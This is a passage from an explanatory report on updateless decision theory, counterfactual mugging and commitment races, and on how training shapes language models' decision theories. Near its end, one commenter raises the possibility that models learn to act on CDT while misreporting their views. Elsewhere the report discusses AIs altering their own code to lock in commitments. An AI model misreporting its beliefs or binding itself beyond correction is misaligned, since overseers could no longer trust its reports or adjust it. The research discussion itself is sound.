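which holds whenever *r* is below about 99%. So a doubt of just over 1% is enough. The tenth decimal digit of pi is 5, as many people know by heart. An agent whose prior was slightly unsure of that would hand over $100 for the sake of a world in which the tenth digit is even.

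The prior also cannot leave out all arithmetic, because the agent needs some to work out that half of $10,000 is more than half of $100 and that Omega's calculation will match its own. The prior must therefore include enough mathematics for the agent to recognise a good bargain, but not enough for it to know how this one turned out. Nobody has a principled rule for how much to include. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on agents whose mathematical beliefs improve over time, reports that their framework still left open exactly what such an agent should update on.

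The lack of an account of logical counterfactuals was harmless in Nesov's original case, but it matters here. A world with a different digit of pi might differ in other ways as well. For that reason, one of Demski's readers would pay when Omega used a coin but leaned towards never paying when it used a digit. Omega could also look up the digits beforehand and choose an odd one. As a safeguard, Soto suggests that Omega ask you for a random number before you know the game and then use the digit in that position.

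Ignoring a fact also has disadvantages outside the game. If the only other use for the digit were to answer a question on a quiz show, the AI could use its knowledge there and ignore it when Omega asked for money. But agents seldom know in advance how a fact will matter. Soto concludes that agents face a trade-off between the benefits of learning and those of cooperating with the selves they might have been.

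### Open-minded updatelessness

One response to these problems is to let the prior change. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that discover possibilities they hadn't thought of, like a player who learns of a rule halfway through a board game. A "closed-minded" agent sticks to its original plan. An "open-minded" agent follows the policy that is best under the prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about. Unlike an agent that updates in the ordinary way, an open-minded agent that sees tails still pays Omega, because the revised prior also gives a fair coin a probability of one half.

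Demski defends a broader version, in which the agent can also incorporate what it has learned into its prior. He starts from a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega tosses a coin once and, after tails, asks you for $100 every week forever. After heads, it would have given you $10,000 every week in which it predicted that you would have paid after tails. The calculation is the same each week, so an updateless agent never stops paying. After a hundred weeks, it has spent $10,000 for the sake of a result that never happened. Demski expects that many people who paid gladly in the first week will by then feel foolish, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin. Some of his readers did not feel this way and thought the arrangement was a good bet for life.

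He sketches a condition called "eventual learning". The agent follows UDT with the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward without limit. Suppose an AI always uses its beliefs from a year earlier. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the AI always pays after tails, because a year earlier it didn't know the result. If Omega keeps using the result of a single toss, the AI pays for a year and then stops. In Lizard World, it stops refusing Omega a year after it learns that it is on Earth.

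The obvious objection is that this gives up expected value as judged before the toss, which was the reason to pay. Ignoring interest, paying every week for a year is worth 52 × $4,950, or $257,400, by that standard, and continuing to pay would be worth more. An AI that expected such a game would want to remove its open-mindedness. Demski replies that the objection assumes the original prior is correct. If he can see that a broad prior makes UDT act on nonsense, a rational agent can see it too and will have a reason to change itself. Still, he presents eventual learning as a way to show that UDT can refuse to learn, and doesn't insist that rationality requires eventual learning.

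His best argument concerns design. He imagines a critic who proposes giving an AI exactly our own prior, because a broader one would lead it to make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in, and one that contained more knowledge would rule out bargains we would endorse. But nobody can write down their own prior. Suppose the designers had narrowed it to two candidates, and an AI that gave each a weight of one half would cause what the right prior would judge a catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which was right and drop the other, which means updating on that question. Designers who aren't sure of their prior therefore have a reason not to build an AI that can never revise it, though this doesn't show that the AI should update on Omega's coin.

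Demski also considers treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Under Nash bargaining, a standard method in economics, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. Suppose an AI has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times on the strength of one toss:

| Times the AI pays | Money after tails | Money after heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
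| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The AI pays twice, whereas one that maximised expected money would pay all five times. Demski admits this is only a sketch. The tails side gets nothing for its $200, so it has no reason to join the bargain unless it gains from some larger arrangement.

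### The commitment race

Omega's rules never change, but other agents may adjust their behaviour to fit what they expect an AI to do. The game of Chicken shows how an updateless agent can then do badly. Two drivers head towards each other, and each may keep going or swerve. Suppose that a crash costs each driver 10, swerving while the other keeps going costs 1, and keeping going while the other swerves costs nothing. Each can commit to keeping going before learning what the other will do, or can wait. If both wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, at an average cost of 0.5 each. A driver's results are:

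| | Other driver commits | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | −10 | 0 |
| Wait | −1 | −0.5 |

If *q* is the probability that the other driver commits, committing is worth −10*q* and waiting is worth −0.5 − 0.5*q*. Committing is better when *q* is below 1/19, or about 5%. Suppose each driver thinks there is a 2% chance that the other will commit. Each then expects −0.2 from committing and −0.51 from waiting, so both commit and each loses 10.

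Finding out more before committing can leave an agent open to exploitation. In a game of chicken, a driver who will look and then swerve if necessary can be pushed around by anyone who foresees this, because the other driver only has to commit to going straight. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences therefore want to make commitments as early as possible, when they know least. "Early" here means before learning of the other agent's commitment, whatever the order in time, and an agent can learn of a commitment just by thinking carefully about how the other reasons. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once.

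Two parties can end up in a fight even if neither is greedy. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. For one, it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution. For the other, it means demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose two AIs are dividing $100. The first values every dollar equally, and the second values money by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less to it. The Nash solution gives the first AI $66.67, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the second $38.20. If each insists on the solution that gives it more, their demands total $104.87, and they could go to war over a difference of less than $5.

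Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligent AI's foresight may not prevent this, because AIs face the pressure to commit while they are still immature. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but an AI can alter its code to bind itself more firmly than a person can. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

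*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI could resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A more modest claim remained, that when both sides race, the method can stop a slight overlap in their demands from escalating into disaster. That would help the two AIs that are $4.87 apart, but not two drivers who have both committed to keep going.

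Open-mindedness helps with some of these mistakes, but it can also be exploited. Macé and colleagues consider a driver facing a predictor that normally swerves if it foresees that she will keep going whatever it does. She has never considered that it might be reckless and keep going regardless, until she sees it keep going. Suppose her revised prior gives recklessness a probability of 20%. Always keeping going is now worth −10 × 0.2, or −2, while swerving when the other keeps going is worth −1, so she swerves. But a normal predictor that foresees this will keep going to make her think of the reckless kind. Against a normal predictor, she therefore loses 1 by being open-minded.

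A closed-minded driver avoids that loss but crashes into every reckless predictor she meets. Macé and colleagues show that no general rule both picks the best policy under the revised prior and protects the agent from such manipulation. They would accept that the agent is sometimes exploited. In this example, the revised prior supports their position whenever it puts the probability of recklessness above 10%.

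### Does an updateless agent have to fear information?

Some alignment researchers expected superintelligent AIs to avoid these conflicts by being updateless. In February 2024, Soto argued that they were wrong. Updatelessness helps an agent cooperate with the selves it might have been because they all share a prior, but two different agents may not. If each thinks the other is likely to back down, both may do what is best under their own priors and end up with the worst outcome for both.

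He also rejected the seemingly easy solution of learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence. Otherwise, the agent has already made the decision from its prior, so it is updateless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of an agent afraid of information. For an updateless agent, learning means responding to news as its past self would have wanted. It has no need to stay ignorant unless some perverse agent is willing to accept a loss to punish it for having learned something. Learning something can't put it in conflict with its past self or its other possible selves.

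Yudkowsky is right that an updateless agent can still learn. A driver whose policy is to keep going whatever she sees can still watch the other car. Soto accepted this and said that he had caricatured the agent for a general audience. His argument holds without the caricature, because two drivers with that policy will crash even if each sees the other coming. Each driver must decide from her prior whether to let her *action* depend on what she learns, and Soto had seen no convincing argument that the priors of different superintelligences would lead them to compatible answers.

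Greater intelligence may not fix this. As an AI improves, it gets better at beating a human at Go, but not at beating a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining may be more like playing against the copy, since smarter agents find better ways both to cooperate and to grab a little more. In his judgment, the chance that most superintelligences would converge on one high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily is below one half.

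One reader proposed a policy to discourage bullies. Suppose you discover that the other driver has already committed to going straight. You could swerve and lose 1. Under the policy, you instead keep going with probability *r*, so the bully expects −10*r* rather than the −0.5 available from the coin toss. If the bully can foresee your policy, any *r* above 5% makes committing worse for the bully than waiting. At 5%, you expect −1.45, which is 0.45 worse than swerving, whenever you meet a bully the policy has failed to deter.

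Refusing to swerve for a bully has the same structure as paying Omega. Once the other driver has committed, driving on can only hurt you, and the policy benefits you in the cases where a bully foresaw it and held back. That benefit also depends on both sides agreeing about what counts as bullying. Soto pointed out that the other side might have a policy of punishing people whose idea of fairness differs from its own, and whether you should expect that again depends on your prior.

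### Updating on some things and not others

Many designs fall between updating on everything and updating on nothing. The table shows what some of them do when Omega asks for $100, assuming that Omega's forecast tracks the AI's design and that a fully updateless AI starts from a prior in which both coins and digits are uncertain.

| Design | Coin tossed after the AI was built | Coin whose result the AI knew when it was built | Digit of pi the AI has computed since |
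|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on everything | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless from the moment it was built | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Updateless about observations but not computations | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Uses its beliefs from a year ago, or its initial beliefs if it is younger | Pays for about a year after learning the result | Refuses | Pays for about a year after computing it |
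| Updateless about everything | Pays | Pays | Pays |

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* recommends the design in the second row to an agent that can modify itself. The agent should become updateless with respect to the beliefs it holds when it modifies itself, and needn't go back to an earlier state of ignorance. This fits the designer's argument, since a CDT designer has no reason to want an AI that pays on a coin already known to have landed tails.

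It doesn't follow that an agent that was never modified should pay. Defenders of updatelessness sometimes say that the agent is choosing a policy, and that paying is the policy that makes the most money even from the agent's current standpoint. DiGiovanni replies, about the transparent Newcomb problem, that the updateless policy makes the most money only according to a prior the agent no longer holds. Insisting on that prior assumes that the agent should be updateless, which is what the defenders were supposed to prove. He allows that it may be reasonable for an agent to talk itself into being updateless beforehand.

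Sylvester Kollin has questioned another standard argument, that updating makes an agent inconsistent over time. What academic decision theorists call a "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it. Before Omega's toss, she foresees that she would refuse to pay after tails, so she never makes a plan to pay and then breaks it. Dai answered that she would still turn herself into a payer if she could, so she doesn't endorse her own way of choosing. Kollin agreed that this seems likely. Soto explained that by instability he meant that an agent could gain from making commitments. Kollin thought this came close to assuming the conclusion and asked why instability in that sense should count against a theory at all.

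A reader of Soto's, horrified by the complications of ignoring mathematics, suggested the line between observations and computations in the third row. An AI with this design is never worse off for thinking clearly, and the reader hoped that commitment races would then end sensibly. The reader accepted losing money to an Omega that uses digits of pi, because such an Omega seemed unlikely to turn up. Soto objected that there may be no sharp boundary between the two kinds of information, and that other AIs might not respect it. An AI that updates on its reasoning about an opponent can still be pushed around by an opponent that has committed, and this kind of bargaining is a much more realistic concern than an Omega that uses digits of pi.

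An updateless agent that uses evidential reasoning may also not want its later self to choose freely, because the later choice is evidence about different things than its present choice is. One of Demski's readers compared a person deciding what to program into an AI with that AI's own choice a thousand years later. The person's decision is probably correlated mostly with those of other humans, and the AI's mostly with those of other superintelligences. If so, the person might prefer to fix the AI's behaviour now. Demski accepted that UDT must assume there is no such difference in order to be stable, and that this is a large assumption.

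In the July 2026 essay *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, by contrast, the agent starts with whatever CDT recommends. It then looks for other processes that match its own decision-making, using ordinary methods such as comparing code, testing itself and the other process on many inputs, and running randomised trials of anyone who claims to predict people. It departs from CDT only if it finds a match that is probably real and that it can benefit from. These checks would help against impostors, and the agent doesn't need a theory of what would follow if arithmetic were different.

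But the procedure doesn't settle whether to pay Omega. Even if the agent confirms that Omega's forecast matches its own choice, it can profit from the match only when judged from before the coin toss. The essay's four steps don't specify whether to use that viewpoint, so a designer would still have to choose.

The essay also argues that a predictor who acts on what you *would have done* is another player in a game. It recasts MacAskill's Bomb as a ransomware attack, in which a criminal encrypts a company's data only after predicting that the company will pay, because attacking a company that refuses costs the criminal money. A company that never pays will occasionally be attacked by mistake and lose its data, but its refusal to pay is also why it is attacked so rarely. Games often require a loss in one branch to gain in others, and the essay expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle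 whether to judge the branch or the policy.

The comparison suits threats better than counterfactual mugging, because refusing to pay Omega doesn't make tails less likely. The prior is also harder to fix in advance for threats. The right policy towards criminals depends on how well they predict whether the company will pay and how much they lose from a failed attack, and both can change after the company adopts its policy. An AI that couldn't revise its estimates of either might keep refusing even after the criminals stopped making predictions and began attacking everyone.

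## Does training produce agents that pay, and what do current models do?

Developers make a language model by training a neural network on a huge amount of text, then adjusting it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training makes whatever scored well more likely. They don't write in a decision theory or a prior, so building an agent that pays means getting training to produce that disposition. The designer's argument gives developers a reason to want this disposition, but common training methods push toward refusing to pay because of how they attribute rewards to choices.

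### A worked example

The following example is original to this report. Suppose an agent that hears "tails" pays with probability *q*. If the coin lands heads, Omega runs a copy of the agent on the same request and hands over $10,000 if the copy pays. The agent's expected return is

0.5 × $10,000*q* − 0.5 × $100*q* = $4,950*q*

The slope is +4,950, so the return keeps rising until the agent always pays.

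Policy-gradient methods try to find this slope from experience and move *q* in whichever direction looks better. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, takes each recorded choice and multiplies the reward by the rate at which the logarithm of that choice's probability changes with *q*. This rate is 1/*q* for paying and −1/(1 − *q*) for refusing. Suppose the record contains only what the agent itself did. On heads it did nothing, so those games add nothing to the estimate. On tails it either paid and lost $100 or refused and lost nothing, so the estimated slope is

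0.5 × [*q* × (−100) × 1/*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0 × (−1/(1 − *q*))] = −50

The estimate is −50 whatever *q* is, so the agent learns to refuse. Its winnings on heads shrink as it learns, but REINFORCE doesn't attribute that loss to its choices on tails. The method assumes that a policy affects the reward only through the recorded choices, and Omega's copy violates that assumption.

Now suppose the developer also records the copy's choice, without changing the game or the learning rule. The heads games then contribute 0.5 × *q* × 10,000 × 1/*q*, or 5,000. The total is 4,950, which is the true slope, and the agent learns to pay.

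If Omega reads *q* directly from the agent's code, there is no second choice to record. The developer could instead make small random changes to the agent, play many games with each version and keep the changes that go with higher average winnings. A version with *q* = 0.5 averages $2,475 and one with *q* = 0.6 averages $2,970, so this method also teaches the agent to pay. The process is slow because winnings vary widely between games, and telling these two versions apart would take roughly a thousand games with each.

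A developer can also change the score. Oesterheld (2019) pointed out that an agent trying to maximise an overseer's score is guided by two decision theories, its own and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. Suppose an overseer grades what the agent does after tails. If she scores paying by its expected value before the toss, she gives it +4,950, and even the version of REINFORCE that taught refusal now teaches the agent to pay. If she scores it by its result after tails, she gives it −100. Anyone who grades such choices therefore takes a side on updating, knowingly or not.

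Training could also teach an agent to pay by rewarding a reputation for paying. If Omega returns many times during one training run and predicts the agent's choices from its record, paying now leads to later rewards, and standard training methods reinforce actions that are followed by rewards. It is unclear whether an agent trained this way would still pay an Omega who will never return.

### What learners do when someone predicts them

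In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a related result about value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings in each situation and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy while still trying every action now and then, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning no other action would do better given that the agent follows that policy.

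In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*, the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box is worth 10*p* on average, and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5. An agent that always takes one box therefore gets 10, while one that always takes both gets 5. But taking both brings 5 more whatever *p* is, so only two-boxing is ratifiable, and a learner that settles on a policy must settle on two-boxing even though it earns less.

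The same reasoning applies to Omega. After tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, whatever the agent's policy, so refusing is the only ratifiable choice. But Bell and colleagues show that learners that stop exploring need to meet only a weaker condition, which any policy of always doing the same thing satisfies. An agent that already pays and never tries refusing could therefore go on paying. So might a language model that is almost certain to pay when reinforcement learning begins, because training can't reward a refusal that never occurs.

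Ordinary learning sometimes finds the best policy in these settings. In Death in Damascus, the best policy is to choose between the cities at random, which is also the ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues simulated an uneven version in which the agent should go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They did at least 20,000 runs for each rate at which the learner reduced its randomness, and learners that reduced it slowly enough reliably found the best policy. In some other games, learners never settled on a policy. Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods, the kind in the worked example, for later research.

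An earlier, simpler experiment seems to point the other way. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that basic learners in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma came to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The difference probably depends on what the predictor forecasts. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem is an ordinary learning task if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The agent takes one box, usually finds the million and learns to do it again, as EDT recommends. But this kind of learner would still refuse to pay Omega, because paying after tails is never followed by a reward, so learning to one-box isn't evidence that an agent would learn to pay.

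Another approach is to build an agent that compares whole policies from the start. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, using infra-Bayesianism, a theory designed for agents whose hypotheses about the world may all be wrong. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, which averages over its hypotheses, an infra-Bayesian agent can decline to assign probabilities to some of them, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

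In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and a predictor with accuracy R reads the agent's policy. Always taking only the opaque box, instead of both, raises the chance of getting the $10 by 2R − 1 but gives up the $1, so it pays more on average when R is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. However, the agent didn't have to learn anything, because the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

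Their agents did have to learn in a game with two levers, where the lever that usually gave the higher reward might also be a trap. When 99% of worlds contained the trap, a Bayesian agent that expected it in only 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds contained the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowered its score. Its median shortfall from the best possible score was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

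Infra-Bayesian updating somewhat resembles updatelessness. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent keeps a record of what its policy would have earned there, so after tails a payer's record would include $5,000 for the heads branch. But the agent then rescales its values, and with only one precise hypothesis this reduces to ordinary updating, so the agent would refuse to pay. Aryal and colleagues didn't test counterfactual mugging, and the result would probably depend on how one programmed the game.

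### What language models say they favour

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about decision theory before any reinforcement learning begins, so their attitudes may come from that text. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had a language model write new versions of Newcomb's problem, tested models on them, and found that the models tended to take one box. More recently, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reported that all the major models said they would take one box, though its author did not claim to have tested this rigorously.

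An answer of "one box" could come from a model that accepts EDT, one that accepts FDT, or one that doesn't understand the problem. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions that separates understanding from preference. The benchmark is now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model can reason about predictors and copies. The other 130 ask which choices and arguments the model favours, and have no correct answers.

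Current models do very well on the first kind of question. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly, where guessing would score 40%. Confusion about the theories is therefore unlikely to explain the best models' stated preferences.

More capable models also tend to favour EDT over CDT, a trend that Oesterheld and colleagues first noticed and Anthropic found again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. But EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions, so a model whose answers nearly all match EDT might be following either theory. The two theories disagree about whether to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging, so the overall score is nearly useless for predicting what a model would do there.

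Cooper, who helped develop the benchmark, went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT and set aside those that also measure something else, which left 17. On 13 of them, EDT, its updateless version and FDT all recommend the same answer, so Opus was disagreeing with all three. Ordinary EDT differs from the updateless theories on only two. Departing from EDT on those might be a sign of updateless thinking, but two are far too few to tell.

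The questions that Cooper set aside show how hard it is to measure attitudes. In one, a programmer asks her AI assistant whether it has any concerns about a program she has written. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that follows CDT more than EDT, and the question is whether it has to warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a model could think EDT is correct and still see no duty to warn her.

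Asking models directly which decision theory is correct gives a clearer result. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* mentions that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 samples. Fable often added that it favoured LessWrong's theories more generally. FDT recommends paying Omega, so both models would pay if they acted on their stated views.

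### Training a model to defect

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows that reinforcement learning can change such opinions. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In one version, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that one gets 2 and the other loses 1.

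At each step of training, Kimi produced 16 answers to a prompt, and each answer's grade was its average score against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors, so its grade is (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven other defectors, so its grade is 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though everyone gets 1 if all 16 cooperate and 0 if all 16 defect. As in the worked example, the method credits each choice only with its own effect, not with the effects of what the same policy does elsewhere.

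After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory, based on 1,000 samples. On 24 of DTBench's attitude questions, it switched from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on two it switched the other way. The training included no abstract questions about decision theory. The experimenters stress that they chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to observe, and that they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models.

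One commenter thought that a training method must be broken if the average score falls during training. Another replied that the theory predicts this fall, because the method improves a policy against opponents that it treats as fixed. After training, Kimi would do better than the original Kimi against the same opponent. Developers who want to prevent the fall can reward the pair's total score, which is one point for each player that cooperates, so that cooperating adds a point whatever the copy does.

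A shared reward wouldn't by itself teach a model to pay Omega, since a model can cooperate with its copies and still refuse to pay after tails. Another commenter suggested training with random changes to the whole model, as in the worked example, which might teach it to pay. In Parfit's hitchhiker, versions of the model that pay the driver would get rescued more often, so this training would favour them. It should also favour versions that pay Omega, because it compares the average winnings of whole policies.

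Commenters also disagreed about what companies will train. One expected commercial pressure to produce something like Son-of-CDT, since companies want their AI systems to work well together but gain nothing from giving them sounder views about decision theory. Another thought that training models to cooperate with their copies would push them towards EDT, FDT or UDT, because those are the theories in the training text that recommend such cooperation. The first replied that a model could just as easily learn to reason about what its developer would want. Such a model would pay Omega whenever its developer would have wanted to build a model that pays.

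If reinforcement learning favours CDT, it is puzzling that more capable models say they favour its rivals. One of DTBench's developers took this as evidence that AI companies don't yet do much multi-agent training of the kind that would push models towards CDT. Another commenter raised the more worrying possibility that models are learning to act on CDT and to misreport what they think.

### Do models cooperate with others like themselves?

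*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) provides some evidence about choices rather than opinions. The researchers had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for points, using the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's example, which give each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. They told each model that the other player's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times.

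When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With it, the results varied a great deal:

| Model | Response to the stated similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
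| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most, 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then fell to zero at higher levels |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

Ten samples are enough to show that GPT 5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro behave differently, but a figure such as Haiku's 70% could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Kundu and colleagues chose most of the models partly because they were affordable to run, so the results may not hold for the companies' most capable models.

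The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated mostly did so to get more points for themselves, and seldom for the sake of the other player. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. If *b* is that probability and the other player otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2*b* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above 50%. Kundu and colleagues then gave each player 3 or 7 extra points whenever the other cooperated, which lowers the threshold to 20% or about 11%. With these bonuses, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%.

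Evidential reasoning recommends refusing to pay Omega after the coin lands tails. A model that cooperates with its copies because of such reasoning may therefore be no more willing to pay than one that always defects.

The models also accepted the similarity score too readily. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone makes decisions. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored those scores, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. When the models had to judge another model's similarity themselves, they tended to overestimate it. On a test of difficult academic questions, for instance, they rated one another as much more alike than their answers were.

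### Would a model that favours FDT actually pay?

None of these studies reports a result for counterfactual mugging. Cooper doesn't describe the two questions on which ordinary and updateless EDT differ, and neither the Kimi experiment nor the similarity study includes a case in which a model has already learned that it can gain nothing. Any prediction about whether current models would pay is therefore largely a guess based on what they write about decision theory.

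There are two reasons to distrust that guess. A model that has read LessWrong can name FDT as the correct theory without using it to make decisions, just as a philosophy student can pass an exam on utilitarianism without ever giving to charity. Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. When the experimenters asked the trained Kimi whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, it said yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training. When they asked instead whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it never said yes, before or after training. Its written reasoning shows it persuading itself that cooperation is rational.

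The Kimi experiment, however, is some evidence that a model's choices and stated views are connected, since training that changed Kimi's choices also changed its stated views. One commenter predicted that the most capable models would make FDT-like choices in real decisions, in line with their stated views, and wanted a benchmark to test this.

Such a test is feasible because anyone who can run a model can play Omega honestly. The experimenter would toss a coin. On tails, she would tell the model the rules and the result, then ask for part of a budget it needs for some task. On heads, she would run the model separately on the tails message and add to its budget only if it paid in that run. The model would have to know it was in the real game, since otherwise it might pay because it thought it was the simulation. She would also need a control in which someone asks for the same sum with no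 coin toss or reward. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model that pays equally often in both cases is probably just doing what people ask.

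## How much does the safety of advanced AI depend on this choice?

Anyone with a copy of an AI can find out how it will respond to an offer before making it. People can't do this to one another, which is the main reason to think these dilemmas matter more for AI systems than for humans. Suppose a company uses an AI to sell a machine that is worth $60 to the company and $100 to a buyer. The buyer tests one price after another on a copy of the AI, finds the lowest price it accepts, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at that price. An AI that judges each offer only by the effects of accepting it will take anything above $60, so it gets $60.01, while an AI that refuses anything below $80 gets $80. If an offer of $60.01 does arrive, the second AI loses a cent by refusing and gains nothing.

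Refusing low offers is closer to refusing blackmail than to paying in counterfactual mugging, because a policy of refusal makes low offers rare, which benefits the AI in the world it is in. A closer match to counterfactual mugging would be two AIs competing for a $100 million contract that the customer awards by a fair lottery. Each AI can read the other's code, and each values money at the square root of the amount in millions of dollars. If the winner keeps everything, each AI has an expected value of 0.5 × √100, or 5. If each would give half to a rival that would have done the same, each gets √50, or about 7.1, whoever wins. But an AI that knows it has won lowers its own value from 10 to about 7.1 by sharing, and gets nothing in return.

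In both examples the other side reads the finished code, so even a designer who accepts CDT would build an AI that holds out for $80 and shares the contract. The choice of theory matters more when an AI has to work out its own response to a situation nobody foresaw, which is likely to happen more often as AI systems make more decisions.

### Would an AI outgrow a bad decision theory?

Yudkowsky has argued that a highly capable AI that fixes weaknesses in its way of deciding won't necessarily arrive at the decision theory its designers want, because more than one decision theory is stable under self-improvement. A CDT agent that improves itself becomes Son-of-CDT, not an FDT agent, and then has no reason to change its decision theory again. He compares this to an AI's goals, which don't become the ones people wanted just because the AI becomes more competent.

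A simpler flaw shows how this can happen. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To give the successor consistent preferences, the AI must reverse at least one of its own, for instance by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI considers worse than C. So the original AI has a reason to give its successor the same inconsistent preferences, even though they let others take its money through a series of trades.

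Anthony DiGiovanni is concerned about decisions that an AI can't take back. He imagines AI systems that do what their developers intended and have already made the world safe from catastrophe. Two copies of one system discuss acausal trade, in which agents too far apart to communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will. One copy estimates a probability of 0.213 that distant superintelligences decide as it does. When asked why, it says that its methods worked well in the past, but it can't explain what "worked" means for a bargain whose other side it will never observe. The copies consider consulting more copies, and then their developers' old notes, but they get stuck on how to improve on the notes.

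These copies could not find out by experiment whether they had made a terrible mistake. DiGiovanni argues that people therefore can't leave all such questions to future AI systems, because the first systems people rely on will pass their attitudes on to later ones. An AI that is good at tasks with checkable answers might still have attitudes on these matters that its developers would reject on reflection.

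His argument doesn't favour building in UDT, however. An AI might commit itself to whatever the wisest version of its original self would have wanted, with "wisest" defined in terms of the prior it had then. If it later concluded that priors are the wrong way to think about uncertainty, it couldn't act on that conclusion. DiGiovanni would prefer a commitment that allows such revision, though he thinks nobody yet knows how to specify one. The concern also mostly applies once the more familiar problems of AI safety have been solved, because an AI that ignores its developers' intentions is dangerous whatever it thinks about distant superintelligences.

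### Three reasons to study the subject

The abstract of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls the study of decision theory "necessary" for aligning AI systems that are smarter than humans. Researchers who defend such work can differ on how essential it is. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) identified four arguments for MIRI's wider research programme, which also covers topics such as how an agent should reason about mathematics it hasn't worked out. Three of the arguments imply that aligning smarter-than-human AI is impossible without this research, and the fourth implies only that the research is useful.

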